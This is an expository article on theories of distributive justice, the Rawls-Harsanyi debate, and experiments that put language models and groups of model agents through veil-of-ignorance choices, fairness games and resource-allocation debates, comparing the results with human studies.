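# Language models in distributive justice experiments and economic fairness games

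## Principles of distributive justice and how a model is tested on them

Distributive justice concerns how a society should divide income, goods, opportunities and burdens among its members. Philosophers have argued about it for centuries, and for several decades economists, psychologists and political scientists have also studied it in the laboratory. They give volunteers a sum of money to divide, or ask them to choose among possible income distributions, and treat the choices as evidence of what people find fair. Researchers now run the same experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text to continue the text they are given. Some want to know what a model would recommend if a user asked it to split a budget, and others want to know whether a model can stand in for human volunteers.

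A choice between distributions means little unless we compare it with what a theory of justice would recommend. To compare the theories, suppose a society has three positions, with incomes in, say, thousands of dollars a year, and whoever chooses the distribution is equally likely to end up in any of them.

| Distribution | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Average | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
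| A | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 22 | 36 | 22 | 28 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 50 | 24 | 48 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 24 | 18 | 14 |

### The principles, applied to one menu

Under the utilitarian principle, the best distribution is the one with the largest total or average welfare, which are equivalent when the population size is fixed. Welfare is hard to observe, so experimenters usually use income as a proxy. By income, the utilitarian choice is C, with an average of 24. The standard objection is that the principle is indifferent to inequality. Rigobon (2023) points out in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* that a utilitarian can accept a much wider spread in return for a tiny rise in the average. Moving from B to C raises the average by 2 and cuts the lowest income from 8 to 2.

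Under the maximin principle, the best distribution is the one whose worst-off member has the most, which here is A. Experimenters use maximin as a rough stand-in for the difference principle of John Rawls, the American philosopher who wrote *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, the difference principle permits economic inequalities only when they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and Rawls ranked it below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. His "least advantaged" are also a group, not the single poorest person. *Who are the least advantaged?* notes that Rawls considered counting everyone with less than half the median income. A menu of three incomes leaves all of this out, so an experimenter can claim only that a subject who takes A has made the maximin choice.

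Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, but they give the worst-off person no absolute veto. One way to write this down is the power mean, a family of averages with a single adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{x_1^p + x_2^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The $x$'s are the incomes. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, and C ranks first. As $p$ falls, low incomes weigh more heavily. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and B leads with 18.5. At $p = -1$ D leads B by 15.7 to 15.1, and by $p = -3$ A is slightly ahead of D. As $p$ approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest income alone, which is maximin. The prioritarian choice on this menu therefore depends on $p$. Rigobon constructs a different family that also runs from utilitarian to Rawlsian, and ties its parameter to the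 chooser's risk aversion.

Egalitarians value equality for its own sake. Of the four distributions, A is the most equal, so an egalitarian and a maximin chooser would both pick it. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to add an option, such as a fifth distribution that pays 9 to everyone. A strict egalitarian who cared about nothing else would prefer that distribution to A, although it leaves every position poorer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, treat it as a reason to abandon or modify simple equality. Many egalitarians do modify it. Luck egalitarians, for example, object only to inequalities that people did not choose.

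Sufficientarians hold that what matters is everyone having enough. Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this view with a scarce medicine. Ten people each need five units to survive, but only forty units are available. If the medicine is divided equally, everyone gets four units and all ten die, whereas an unequal division can save eight.

Sufficientarianism needs a threshold and a rule for ranking distributions in which somebody falls short. If the threshold is 10, everyone in A and D has enough, so the two tie, even though D's total is 12 higher. The tie follows from what Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, describe as the negative thesis, that no redistribution is needed among people at or above the threshold. Most sufficientarians accept it, and virtually all also accept a positive thesis, that helping people below the threshold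 comes first. They agree less on how to rank B against C. A headcount ranks them equally, since each leaves one person of three below 10. But the poorest person in B is 2 short and the poorest in C is 8 short, so a sufficientarian who minimises shortfalls prefers B. Basili and colleagues note that some sufficientarians reject the headcount as a guide to policy.

Two further principles maximise average income while limiting how badly or how unequally people may fare. The floor-constraint principle applies this to distributions that guarantee everyone a stated minimum. A floor of 8 rules out distribution C, and B then has the highest average, at 22. The range-constraint principle applies it to distributions whose gap between richest and poorest stays under a stated cap. A cap of 15 rules out B and C, and D has a higher average than A, at 18 versus 14. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing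 Justice*, presented both principles to groups of students, and most chose the floor constraint.

Frohlich and Oppenheimer required anyone who chose a constraint to name the figure. This matters because a floor constraint can lead to any distribution on the menu, depending on the figure. A floor of 2 leads to C, 8 to B, 10 to D and 12 to A. The principle also differs from sufficientarianism. With a floor of 10, a floor-constraint chooser and a sufficientarian both require at least 10 for everybody, but the floor-constraint chooser then maximises the average, and so has a reason to prefer D to A that the sufficientarian lacks.

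### Rawls against Harsanyi

Much of the experimental work goes back to a dispute over which principle a rational person would choose behind a veil of ignorance, that is, without knowing what position in society they will hold. Rawls called this imagined setting the original position. The parties in it know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own class, talents or idea of a good life, and they must agree, once and for all, on principles to govern their society. Because nobody can tailor the principles to their own advantage, Rawls took whatever they agree on to be fair. The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar device in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls's first paper on the subject, and reached a utilitarian conclusion.

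Rawls's parties follow the maximin rule: they compare societies by their worst positions, as if an enemy were going to assign them their place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought this rational only under three conditions: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities; the outcome that maximin secures is acceptable, so that gains beyond it matter comparatively little; and the alternatives could lead to an outcome the chooser could not accept. He later said that the argument rests mainly on the second and third conditions, and that the ignorance of probabilities plays only a minor role. He thought the original position meets all three, because people's liberties and life prospects are at stake and they cannot renegotiate.

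Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin is a bad rule for decisions generally and therefore for choosing principles of justice. In his best-known example, a New Yorker has two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, a maximin chooser must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is, and by the same logic could never cross a street. In a second example, about ethics, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. As Harsanyi read the difference principle, the doctor should treat the cancer patient because that patient is worse off.

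His alternative has two parts. The chooser assumes an equal chance, $1/n$, of turning out to be any of the $n$ members of a society $S$, and maximises expected utility:

$$EU(S) = \frac{1}{n}\bigl(u_1(S) + u_2(S) + \dots + u_n(S)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the average utility of the society. Someone who thinks only about their own prospects but does not know who they will be therefore ranks societies exactly as a utilitarian does.

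Harsanyi's chooser maximizes average utility, not average income, and experimenters who forget this can misread their results. An extra thousand dollars usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. A common model therefore has utility rise with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount of utility. With natural logarithms, the average utilities are 2.92 for B, 2.83 for D, 2.63 for A and 2.53 for C. Harsanyi's chooser would pick B and rank C last, even though C has the highest average income.

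A subject who wants a floor of 8 would also pick B, so that one choice doesn't show whether the subject is protecting a minimum or weighing up a gamble with no minimum in mind. If a second menu lowers the smallest income in B from 8 to 7 and changes nothing else, a chooser with a floor of 8 has to switch to D, while a chooser with logarithmic utility stays with B. A moderate prioritarian who ranks distributions by their geometric mean would also stay with B, and no change to the incomes can separate this chooser from the one with logarithmic utility, because their rankings agree on every menu. Behind a veil, population shares become probabilities, as *Biases in choices about fairness* (2015) observes, and dislike of risk becomes very hard to distinguish from concern for the poor.

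Rawls objected that the kind of utilities Harsanyi used, which economists infer from choices between gambles, express attitudes to gambling that have no moral significance. Harsanyi thought this was a misunderstanding. He argued that paying $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000 shows how much importance a person attaches to having the larger sum, and that ethics should take that importance into account.

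Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about whether the parties may use probabilities. Rawls rejected probabilities that no evidence supports, but Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser cannot avoid using them. For example, someone who must choose between a bet that pays 100 dollars if a candidate wins an election and one that pays 100 dollars if the candidate loses implicitly judges which result is more likely. On Harsanyi's argument, a maximin chooser acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, which he considered unjustified.

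Harsanyi seems plainly right about everyday gambles, and Rawls agreed. Rawls's example compares a gamble that pays either nothing or $n$ with one that pays either $1/n$ or 1. If $n$ is 100, maximin favours the gamble that pays 0.01 or 1 over the one that pays 0 or 100, which is absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this choice is not absurd if the chooser needs the 0.01 to stay alive. The remaining dispute is whether choosing the basic rules of a society resembles the everyday case or the desperate one.

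An experimental menu resembles the everyday case because it states the odds, deals only in income, and gives no hint that an income of 2 would be unbearable. Rawls also relied on maximin reasoning mainly to defend the basic liberties and fair opportunity. He needed other arguments to defend the difference principle against rivals that already guarantee those things together with a social minimum, and the floor-constraint principle is such a rival once the liberties are in place. So a subject who chooses B over A has not refuted Rawls. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, goes further and argues that the dispute was never really about decision theory. Rawls built his model to express autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, Harsanyi built his to express impersonality, and whether to admit probabilities depends on which ideal one starts from. If Moehler is right, counting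 the choices of students or language models could not settle the dispute.

### The games and the spectator

In other experiments there is no veil of ignorance, and subjects know whose money is whose. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum, say 10 dollars, and decides how much to give a second player, who must accept it and cannot retaliate. A dictator who cared only about money would keep all 10 dollars, so researchers take any gift as a sign of another motive, such as generosity, a norm of sharing or a wish to look decent.

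In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, and a proposer who expected that would offer the smallest amount possible. Turning down 2 dollars out of 10 costs the responder 2 dollars and the proposer 8, so a responder has to give up money to object to an unfair split. A proposer may offer half out of fairness or out of fear of rejection. Comparing the offer with what the same player gives in the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the split, helps to separate these motives. Economists also use choices like these to estimate the strength of a player's inequality aversion, which is the willingness to give up money to make payoffs more equal.

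An impartial spectator divides money or goods among other people and gains nothing from the choice. The spectator might move part of one stranger's earnings to another, or allot a dozen indivisible items among three claimants. Michelbach et al. (2003) used a related approach to study how people apply principles of allocation when they judge income distributions under strict impartiality. Spectator designs appeal to experimenters because spectators will never hold a position in the distribution, so they cannot be choosing it to protect themselves from ending up badly off. A limitation is that spectators give up nothing of their own when they are generous.

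### How a model takes part

Human volunteers read a booklet, may take a comprehension test, and mark an answer. For a language model, a text prompt replaces the booklet. To present the menu above, the experimenter would describe the three positions in the prompt, state that each is equally likely, list options A to D, and ask for one letter, possibly with a reason. Many researchers add a persona, a role for the model to play, such as a student or a selfish player. In a game, the other player may be a second copy of the model, a different model, or just a line in the prompt, such as an offer of 3 dollars. For a group decision, the experimenter runs several copies of the model and passes messages between them.

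A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer is not enough. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at 0 the software always or almost always picks it. The experimenter fixes a temperature, repeats the prompt in perhaps a hundred new conversations and reports the share of each answer.

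The temperature setting affects how often a model gives each answer. A model that replies with a single letter and, at temperature 1, gives B 70 per cent of the time and D 30 per cent would give B about 84 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5 and about 60 per cent at temperature 2. Comparisons with people therefore need care. If a model chooses B in 70 runs out of 100, the result describes one system given one prompt at one setting, not variation in opinion among 100 people, as it would if 70 students out of 100 chose B. More runs give a more precise estimate of that system's tendency but do not add people to the sample.

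Payoffs for models are normally hypothetical. Experimenters usually pay human subjects according to their choices, so that generosity costs them money. A model that "keeps" 7 of 10 dollars in a dictator game receives no money, and in most cases there is no recipient to get the other 3.

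## Groups of model agents choosing a principle of justice

Rawls and Harsanyi each worked out alone what people behind a veil of ignorance would choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubted that one person could predict how people with different values would bargain, so they asked groups of students to agree on a principle and paid them according to the result. More than thirty years later, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of language models in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026). In both experiments, most groups voted for a guaranteed minimum income. But the results are less similar than they appear, and what the vote means depends on how high the groups set the minimum.

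### What the students did

Frohlich and Oppenheimer predicted that people would weigh the fate of the poorest against other things, such as rewards for work, and settle on a compromise that matched neither philosopher's view. For each session they recruited five students from university classes and gave each a booklet describing four principles: maximin, the highest average income, the floor constraint and the range constraint. The students ranked the four and noted how sure they were.

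The next step was a sample menu of four income distributions for a society with five income classes. Deck and colleagues give the chances of landing in each class, from highest to lowest, as 5, 10, 50, 25 and 10 per cent.

| Income class | Chance | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | 10% | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
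| Medium | 50% | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | 25% | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | 10% | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

The averages are calculated from the chances. The booklet left the row for averages blank so that students would notice that an average depends on how many people are in each class. Maximin leads to distribution 4, the highest average to distribution 1, and a floor of $14,000 to distribution 3. Distribution 2 has a lower average and a poorer bottom class than distribution 3, so only a cap on the gap between top and bottom, such as $16,000, leads to it.

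The students then had to pass a short test on the principles. They ranked the principles again and played four rounds for money. In each round, a student chose a principle, which fixed a distribution, and drew a slip from a bag to find out their income class. The experimenters paid one dollar for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what the student would have earned under the other principles. One slip for the lowest class showed $1.30 under maximin and 60 cents under the highest-average principle. This part of the experiment ended with a third ranking.

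In the second part, the five students had to choose one principle for the whole group. They knew that the stakes were much higher and that the distributions might not resemble the earlier ones, but not how many there were or what they contained. If the students agreed unanimously, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the chosen principle. Otherwise, they drew one at random from the full set. Students could also propose their own principles. They talked for about 25 minutes on average, voted by secret ballot, and then ranked the principles one last time.

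The veil of ignorance was therefore thicker in the second part. In the practice rounds, the menus stated the average income, which was also a student's expected winnings, so the students faced roughly the gamble Harsanyi had in mind. A group that cannot see the menu cannot calculate what its members would earn under a principle, which brings it closer to Rawls's original position.

### Where the 34 human groups come from

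Deck and colleagues compare their agents with 34 student groups, citing the 1992 book *Choosing Justice*. The book reports 98 experiments at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, 83 of which required a unanimous choice. The 34 groups are very probably those that ran under what the book calls regular conditions, with ordinary stakes and gains to share instead of losses. Under those conditions, the book lists 26 groups that chose a floor, a range or the highest average. Adding the seven groups that failed to agree and the single maximin group brings the total to 34, and each human count in the replication then matches the book's. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, had already reported the preference for a floor, but the Polish sessions, which make up more than half of the 34, were published later.

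All seven failures happened in Warsaw, because the experimenters there mistakenly asked the students to stop and vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first impasse. In North America, a group could resume discussion as long as any member wanted to, and every group that needed unanimity reached it. So the human rate of disagreement, 7 in 34, mostly reflects how little time the Polish students had for discussion.

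Groups also preferred a floor in the larger set of experiments. Of the 81 groups that made a choice, about 78 per cent chose a floor constraint, ten chose the highest average and one chose maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried wider income gaps, losses from a $40 credit, and a booklet that never mentioned justice. None of these changes significantly affected how high groups set the floor, although some comparisons involved as few as three or four groups on each side.

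### How the agents took the students' place

Human participants arrive at a laboratory study with a memory, a language and a sense of when to speak, but a researcher who replaces them with models has to choose all of these. Deck and colleagues call this process "translation", and they list each choice beside the feature of the human study that it replaces. They warn that without such a list, researchers could adjust their choices until they get the outcome they want.

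Each agent is a language model instructed to behave like a college student. It writes its own notes on what has happened, up to a length limit, and the software includes them in later prompts. Each prompt also contains the agent's name, its bank balance, the current phase of the experiment and the task. The agent's winnings exist only as this balance. The agents rank the principles and play the practice rounds with the original distributions. The book left out some of the probabilities for these distributions, so Deck and colleagues had to fill them in.

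Deck and colleagues dropped the comprehension test because they thought a well-designed prompt made it redundant. This seems optimistic, since the test had caught students who misunderstood the principles, and without it a model's misunderstanding would go undetected. The software only checks that the figure named for a floor or a range is admissible.

The software sets a random speaking order for the group discussion and gives every agent an equal number of turns. On each turn, an agent first writes a private assessment of the situation and then a statement that the others can read. In every round the software asks whether anyone wants to call a vote. If the agents confirm, they vote in a two-stage secret ballot. If they never agree, the discussion stops after a fixed number of rounds, ten by default. Agents cannot question the experimenter or propose a new principle. Deck and colleagues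 justify the second restriction by saying that no new principle emerged among the students. The book reports higher stakes in the group phase but does not give the size of the increase, so Deck and colleagues multiplied the original incomes by a random factor between 2 and 6.

The experiment used 33 groups of model agents, which is close to the number of human groups and divides evenly among three temperature conditions. In one condition the temperature was 0. In the other two, the software drew it at random, from 0 to 1 in one and from 0 to 1.5 in the other.

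The main comparison used three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite). Deck and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2 Experimental, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni 30B A3B) and three other American ones (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). To test the effect of language, they used the Gemini models again, with prompts and personas written in English, Mandarin or Spanish.

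### What the agents chose

| Group's choice | Students | Gemini, main run | Chinese models | Other US models | Gemini, English | Gemini, Mandarin | Gemini, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor constraint | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Range constraint | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failed to agree | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
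| Groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Of the 33 Gemini groups, 29 chose a floor constraint, as did 23 of the 34 student groups. Deck and colleagues conclude that agents have the same favourite as people but converge on it more strongly. The counts only weakly support the claim of stronger convergence. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this wide would occur about 8 times in 100 if students and agents were equally likely to choose a floor. The Warsaw mistake also accounts for much of the gap. Among the groups that agreed, 23 of 27 student groups and 29 of 30 Gemini groups chose a floor, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 18 times in 100.

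The individual rankings are better evidence. Deck and colleagues compared each participant's rankings at the start and end, and found that agents moved towards the group's decision much more than students did. This is believable and not very surprising, because the agents came from one family of models and had the same instruction to act like a student, so they had less to disagree about than five real students.

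Groups of Chinese models chose maximin 14 times in 33, almost as often as a floor, while the other American models chose it 4 times and the Gemini models never did. A gap of 14 to 4 would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred experiments, so it probably reflects a real difference between the models. It is much less clear that their country of origin explains the difference. Each side of the comparison consists of three models, which also differ in size, training and purpose (Grok Code Fast 1, for example, is built for programming). The published counts pool the three, so a single unusual model could account for much of the result. American models also differ from one another. Groups chose the floor constraint 29 times with Gemini, 21 times with the other American models and 15 times with the Chinese models, so the gap between the two American sets is larger than the gap between the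 other American models and the Chinese ones.

**Language.** The Gemini groups failed to agree in 4 of 34 English discussions and 15 of 34 Spanish ones, which is also a larger difference than chance would easily produce. Language mainly affected whether the groups agreed, and had little effect on which principle they chose. All 30 English-language groups that reached a decision chose the floor constraint, as did 17 of the 19 Spanish ones and 27 of the 28 Mandarin ones. Deck and colleagues found that Spanish-language agents began with more varied rankings and kept more of that variety. Because the discussion has a maximum number of rounds, some of the Spanish-language groups that failed to agree may have run out of time, as the Warsaw students did. An experiment with a higher limit could settle this.

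Even the main figure is imprecise, because 29 of 33 groups is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 73 to 95 per cent. Deck and colleagues could have run thousands of groups at little cost, but kept the number low to match the human study. More runs would narrow the range, though they would still describe a handful of models rather than a population. They would also allow separate analysis of the temperature conditions, for which no separate results are available. At temperature 0 the groups differ in little besides random draws and speaking order, so eleven of them provide less independent evidence than eleven groups of students.

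The replication does establish that the principle agents choose depends on design decisions that have no counterpart in the human study. An experimenter who started with the Chinese models would have reported that agents are divided between a floor and maximin. Deck and colleagues make much the same point and add that their results reveal little about why model and language matter.

### Whether a floor means enough

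A sufficientarian would probably vote for the floor constraint, since it is the only principle on the ballot that lets a group choose a minimum income and guarantee it. Someone who wants a high average income, but would accept a slightly lower one to insure against drawing a low income, would probably vote for it too. To tell the two apart, we need to know how high they set the floor and why.

Sixty-one student groups named a figure. The middle half of these figures lay between $10,000 and $13,000 a year, and the full range was $2,000 to $24,000. The averages at the three North American sites ran from about $10,300 to $11,300, a little above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treat as the poverty level. In Poland the average was almost $20,000.

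Floors so close to the poverty level and some of the students' remarks fit a sufficientarian reading. One student wanted everyone to have "the basic things" and added, "After that I don't really care." Yet the groups also bargained over the minimum. When a student asked what would happen if the floor were below subsistence, two others answered that this was where incentive came in. A sufficientarian could accept a low floor if a higher one would shrink the economy and leave more people without enough, but not merely to let people who already have enough earn more. In most sessions, a lottery determined incomes and nobody had to work for them, so students who worried about incentives were presumably thinking of a real economy.

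The level of the floor also depended on opinions the students already held. Their general support for income redistribution and the location of the experiment together explained 57 per cent of the variation between groups. Frohlich and Oppenheimer therefore treat the choice of principle as the product of impartial reasoning and the level of the floor as the outcome of a bargain. If they are right, the level is a poor guide to what people consider enough.

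"Constrained utilitarianism" exactly describes the form of the principle, which maximises the average subject to a minimum, but it explains less well why anyone would hold it. Suppose we change distribution 3 so that the lowest income, received by one person in ten, falls by ten dollars to $13,990, and every other income rises by $3,000. A group with a floor of $14,000 has to reject the change. A utilitarian would accept it unless those ten dollars were worth a great deal to the poorest. Treating a floor as absolute therefore requires some further idea, beyond utilitarianism, about what people are owed.

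Frohlich and colleagues placed the floor constraint outside both camps, with the views that Rawls had called intuitionistic, which balance several values without a general rule for ranking them. Here the values are the position of the worst-off and the expected gain for everyone else. This seems the best reading of the students' discussions, in which people who worried about hunger and people who worried about taxes negotiated the amount of the floor. It does not rule out self-interest, because a floor also protects the person who votes for it.

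The agents' votes cannot be read this way, because Deck and colleagues do not report the floors that the agents set. The effect of a floor constraint depends on how high the floor is, so 29 votes for a floor could reflect very different views. One of the students pointed out that a floor set too high was "kind of like maximizing the floor". For the same reason, the Chinese models' 14 votes for maximin and 15 for a floor may reflect more similar views than they appear to.

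A proper test for sufficientarianism would state how much income people need and then vary the figure. Experimenters could offer a transfer from the richest to the poorest and check whether agents still favour it once the poorest have enough. A prioritarian would still see some value in the transfer, but a sufficientarian would consider it unnecessary. Experimenters could also set a threshold that no available distribution meets. The floor constraint then gives no ranking, but a sufficientarian still has to rank the options, either by how many people fall below the threshold or by how far below it they fall. The replication included neither test, and its ballot had no sufficientarian option.

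### Agents that start with a theory

Unlike the replication, *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gave one agent a theory of justice to defend and had it negotiate with another agent over scarce hospital resources. Each case has eight patients, who differ in medical condition, age, gender, race and social position. The hospital has three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, limited amounts of two medicines, 80 hours of nursing a week and three surgery slots a week. The agents, which run on the open-weight models LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, propose allocations and criticise each other's over three rounds.

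In each debate, one agent draws on documents that set out one of six views: utilitarian, egalitarian, Rawlsian, prioritarian, libertarian, or care ethics, which here gives extra weight to vulnerable patients. The other agent either has no assigned view or has instructions or documents that favour some demographic groups over clinical need, so no debate sets one theory of justice against another. The 600 debates cover every combination of 50 sets of patients, six views and two kinds of opponent.

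A debate of this kind is informative only if the theories recommend different allocations. Chaki and colleagues illustrate this with a cake to be shared among six people, including Alex, who enjoys each extra slice more than the last, and Eli, who doesn't like cake but wants to be included. A utilitarian gives the whole cake to Alex, while a maximin chooser must give Eli a piece.

Chaki and colleagues scored the hospital allocations by calculating the share of needed resources that each patient received, then derived one measure per theory from those shares. The Rawlsian measure is the lowest share any patient received. Against an opponent with no assigned view, the Rawlsian agent scored 0.668 on this measure, below the egalitarian (0.673), care-ethics (0.703) and prioritarian (0.743) agents. The utilitarian agent also scored lower than the prioritarian agent on expected survival, 5.17 to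 5.54. Assigning a theory to an agent therefore does not reliably produce the allocation that the theory recommends.

Chaki and colleagues suspect that language models lean towards prioritarianism whatever view they are assigned, which would fit the left-leaning tendencies other researchers have reported. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. A need counts as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so one unit of medicine counts for as much as ten. An agent can therefore improve its score on nearly every measure at once by spreading medicine and nursing thinly, and it has to choose between patients only when allocating beds, ventilators and surgery slots. The prioritarian documents may just have encouraged agents to spread medicine and nursing across more patients.

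The debates with a biased opponent show more clearly that agents influence each other. Given the same sets of patients, the biased agents' final proposals met on average 6 per cent of the worst-off patient's needs after a debate with a Rawlsian agent and 50 per cent after one with a prioritarian agent. The biased agents also influenced their opponents. Every agent with a theory and reported results scored lower on the Rawlsian measure against a biased opponent than against a neutral one. The Rawlsian agent's score, for example, fell from 0.668 to 0.593.

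Chaki and colleagues also argue that fairness emerges from the exchange, because two agents can reach a joint allocation that is fairer than what either would have proposed alone. Their main results do not establish this, because they include only separate scores for each agent's final proposal and no joint allocation. They also attribute the failure to converge to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. But finding a rule that works for every set of rankings is much harder than reaching a deal between two particular negotiators. Arrow's theorem applied equally to the students in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, and 76 of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision reached one.

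## What a veil of ignorance can hide from a model

The students and model agents in the group experiments all chose behind a veil, so we cannot tell from their votes what difference the veil made. Finding out requires comparing them with choosers who know their position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* and found that the veil generally made them more willing to help the worst-off. The comparison is harder to set up with a model, because a model has no position in society until a prompt gives it one.

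### What the veil does to people

The five online studies had 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a group of four, harvested trees from one of four fields, some dense and some sparse, and earned a bonus that grew with the harvest. An AI assistant could add to the harvest, and the participant chose the principle it would follow. Under one principle, "Collect as many trees as possible", the assistant went to the dense fields, and under the other it helped the players who were worst off at the start. Participants behind the veil chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the control group chose afterwards. The other three players in each group were bots, though the experimenters presented them as human in all but one study.

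Nearly three quarters of the people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, compared with nearly a quarter of the control group. These rough shares come from the description of a chart in Gabriel and McKee (2023), *How can we build human values into AI?*, a post for DeepMind, the AI laboratory that ran the studies. In the same description, the control bar is about half as high as the other, which would put the control group's share above a third.

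The paper reports odds ratios. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio of 2 means the veil doubled those odds.

| Study | Change from the first study | Recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 239 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Real-time video game | 891 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
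| 4 | Participants know the others are bots | 253 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replace the descriptions | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect. The fifth study does not support Gabriel and McKee's claim that the pattern appeared in all five variations. Its participants saw the usual bar charts without a sentence saying what each principle was for. The sample was so small that it could have missed a modest effect, but the result suggests that people behind a veil respond partly to the words that describe a principle. This matters for experiments on language models, which are usually given only words.

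Weidinger and colleagues used a questionnaire about risk to check whether people behind the veil were just protecting themselves against a sparse field. In the first study, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political orientation for at most 2.5 per cent. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness.

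That comparison is lopsided because participants were explaining a choice they had just made, so their explanations were likely to match it better than their answers to general questions about risk. The result of the fourth study is also hard to explain by fairness. Its participants knew that helping the other players would benefit nobody, yet the veil still raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. Self-protection explains this easily. Habit might explain it too, because mentions of fairness still predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8 per cent against 8.9 per cent).

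The effect also lasted after people learned their position. At the end, participants imagined another round in a new field, where the principle they had chosen would no longer benefit some of them. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice, compared with 30 per cent in the control group. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to their principle. Weidinger and Gabriel told the magazine Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample, and that experiments like theirs could not settle the principles for AI without democratic procedures.

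### Four models and one menu of incomes

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, Dong, Ma and colleagues give a similar choice to four models whose weights anyone can download. The study is a 2025 workshop poster with little detail about the prompts and no human comparison group. In the first survey, the model chooses among four societies, each with a high-income and a low-income group, and is told that chance will assign it to one of the two groups.

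| Society | High income | Low income | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| C | $50,000 | $35,000 | $42,500 |
| D | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

All four models avoided A. Phi4 consistently chose D, while gemma3 and qwen3 favoured B or C. The poster describes phi4 as leaning egalitarian and gemma3 as favouring utilitarian or risk-tolerant outcomes.

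The available options can't fully establish either description. D has the highest minimum, the most equal incomes and no risk, so an egalitarian, a maximin chooser and a very cautious gambler would all pick it. A utilitarian who counted income would choose A, and so would anyone indifferent to risk. gemma3 chose B, which has a higher lowest income than A but an average income $10,000 lower. Harsanyi's chooser would also choose B if utility rose with the logarithm of income, so gemma3 may be utilitarian in his sense and still quite averse to risk.

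The second survey adds social mobility, the chance of moving from the low group to the high one, which can be low, moderate or high. Phi4 chose D with high mobility in all 100 runs. But everyone in D earns $40,000, so mobility there changes nobody's income. The four models chose D in 190 of 400 runs, 145 times with high mobility, 45 with moderate and never with low. Choosing the most attractive word to break a tie does no harm here, but it means that wording can decide between options with identical incomes.

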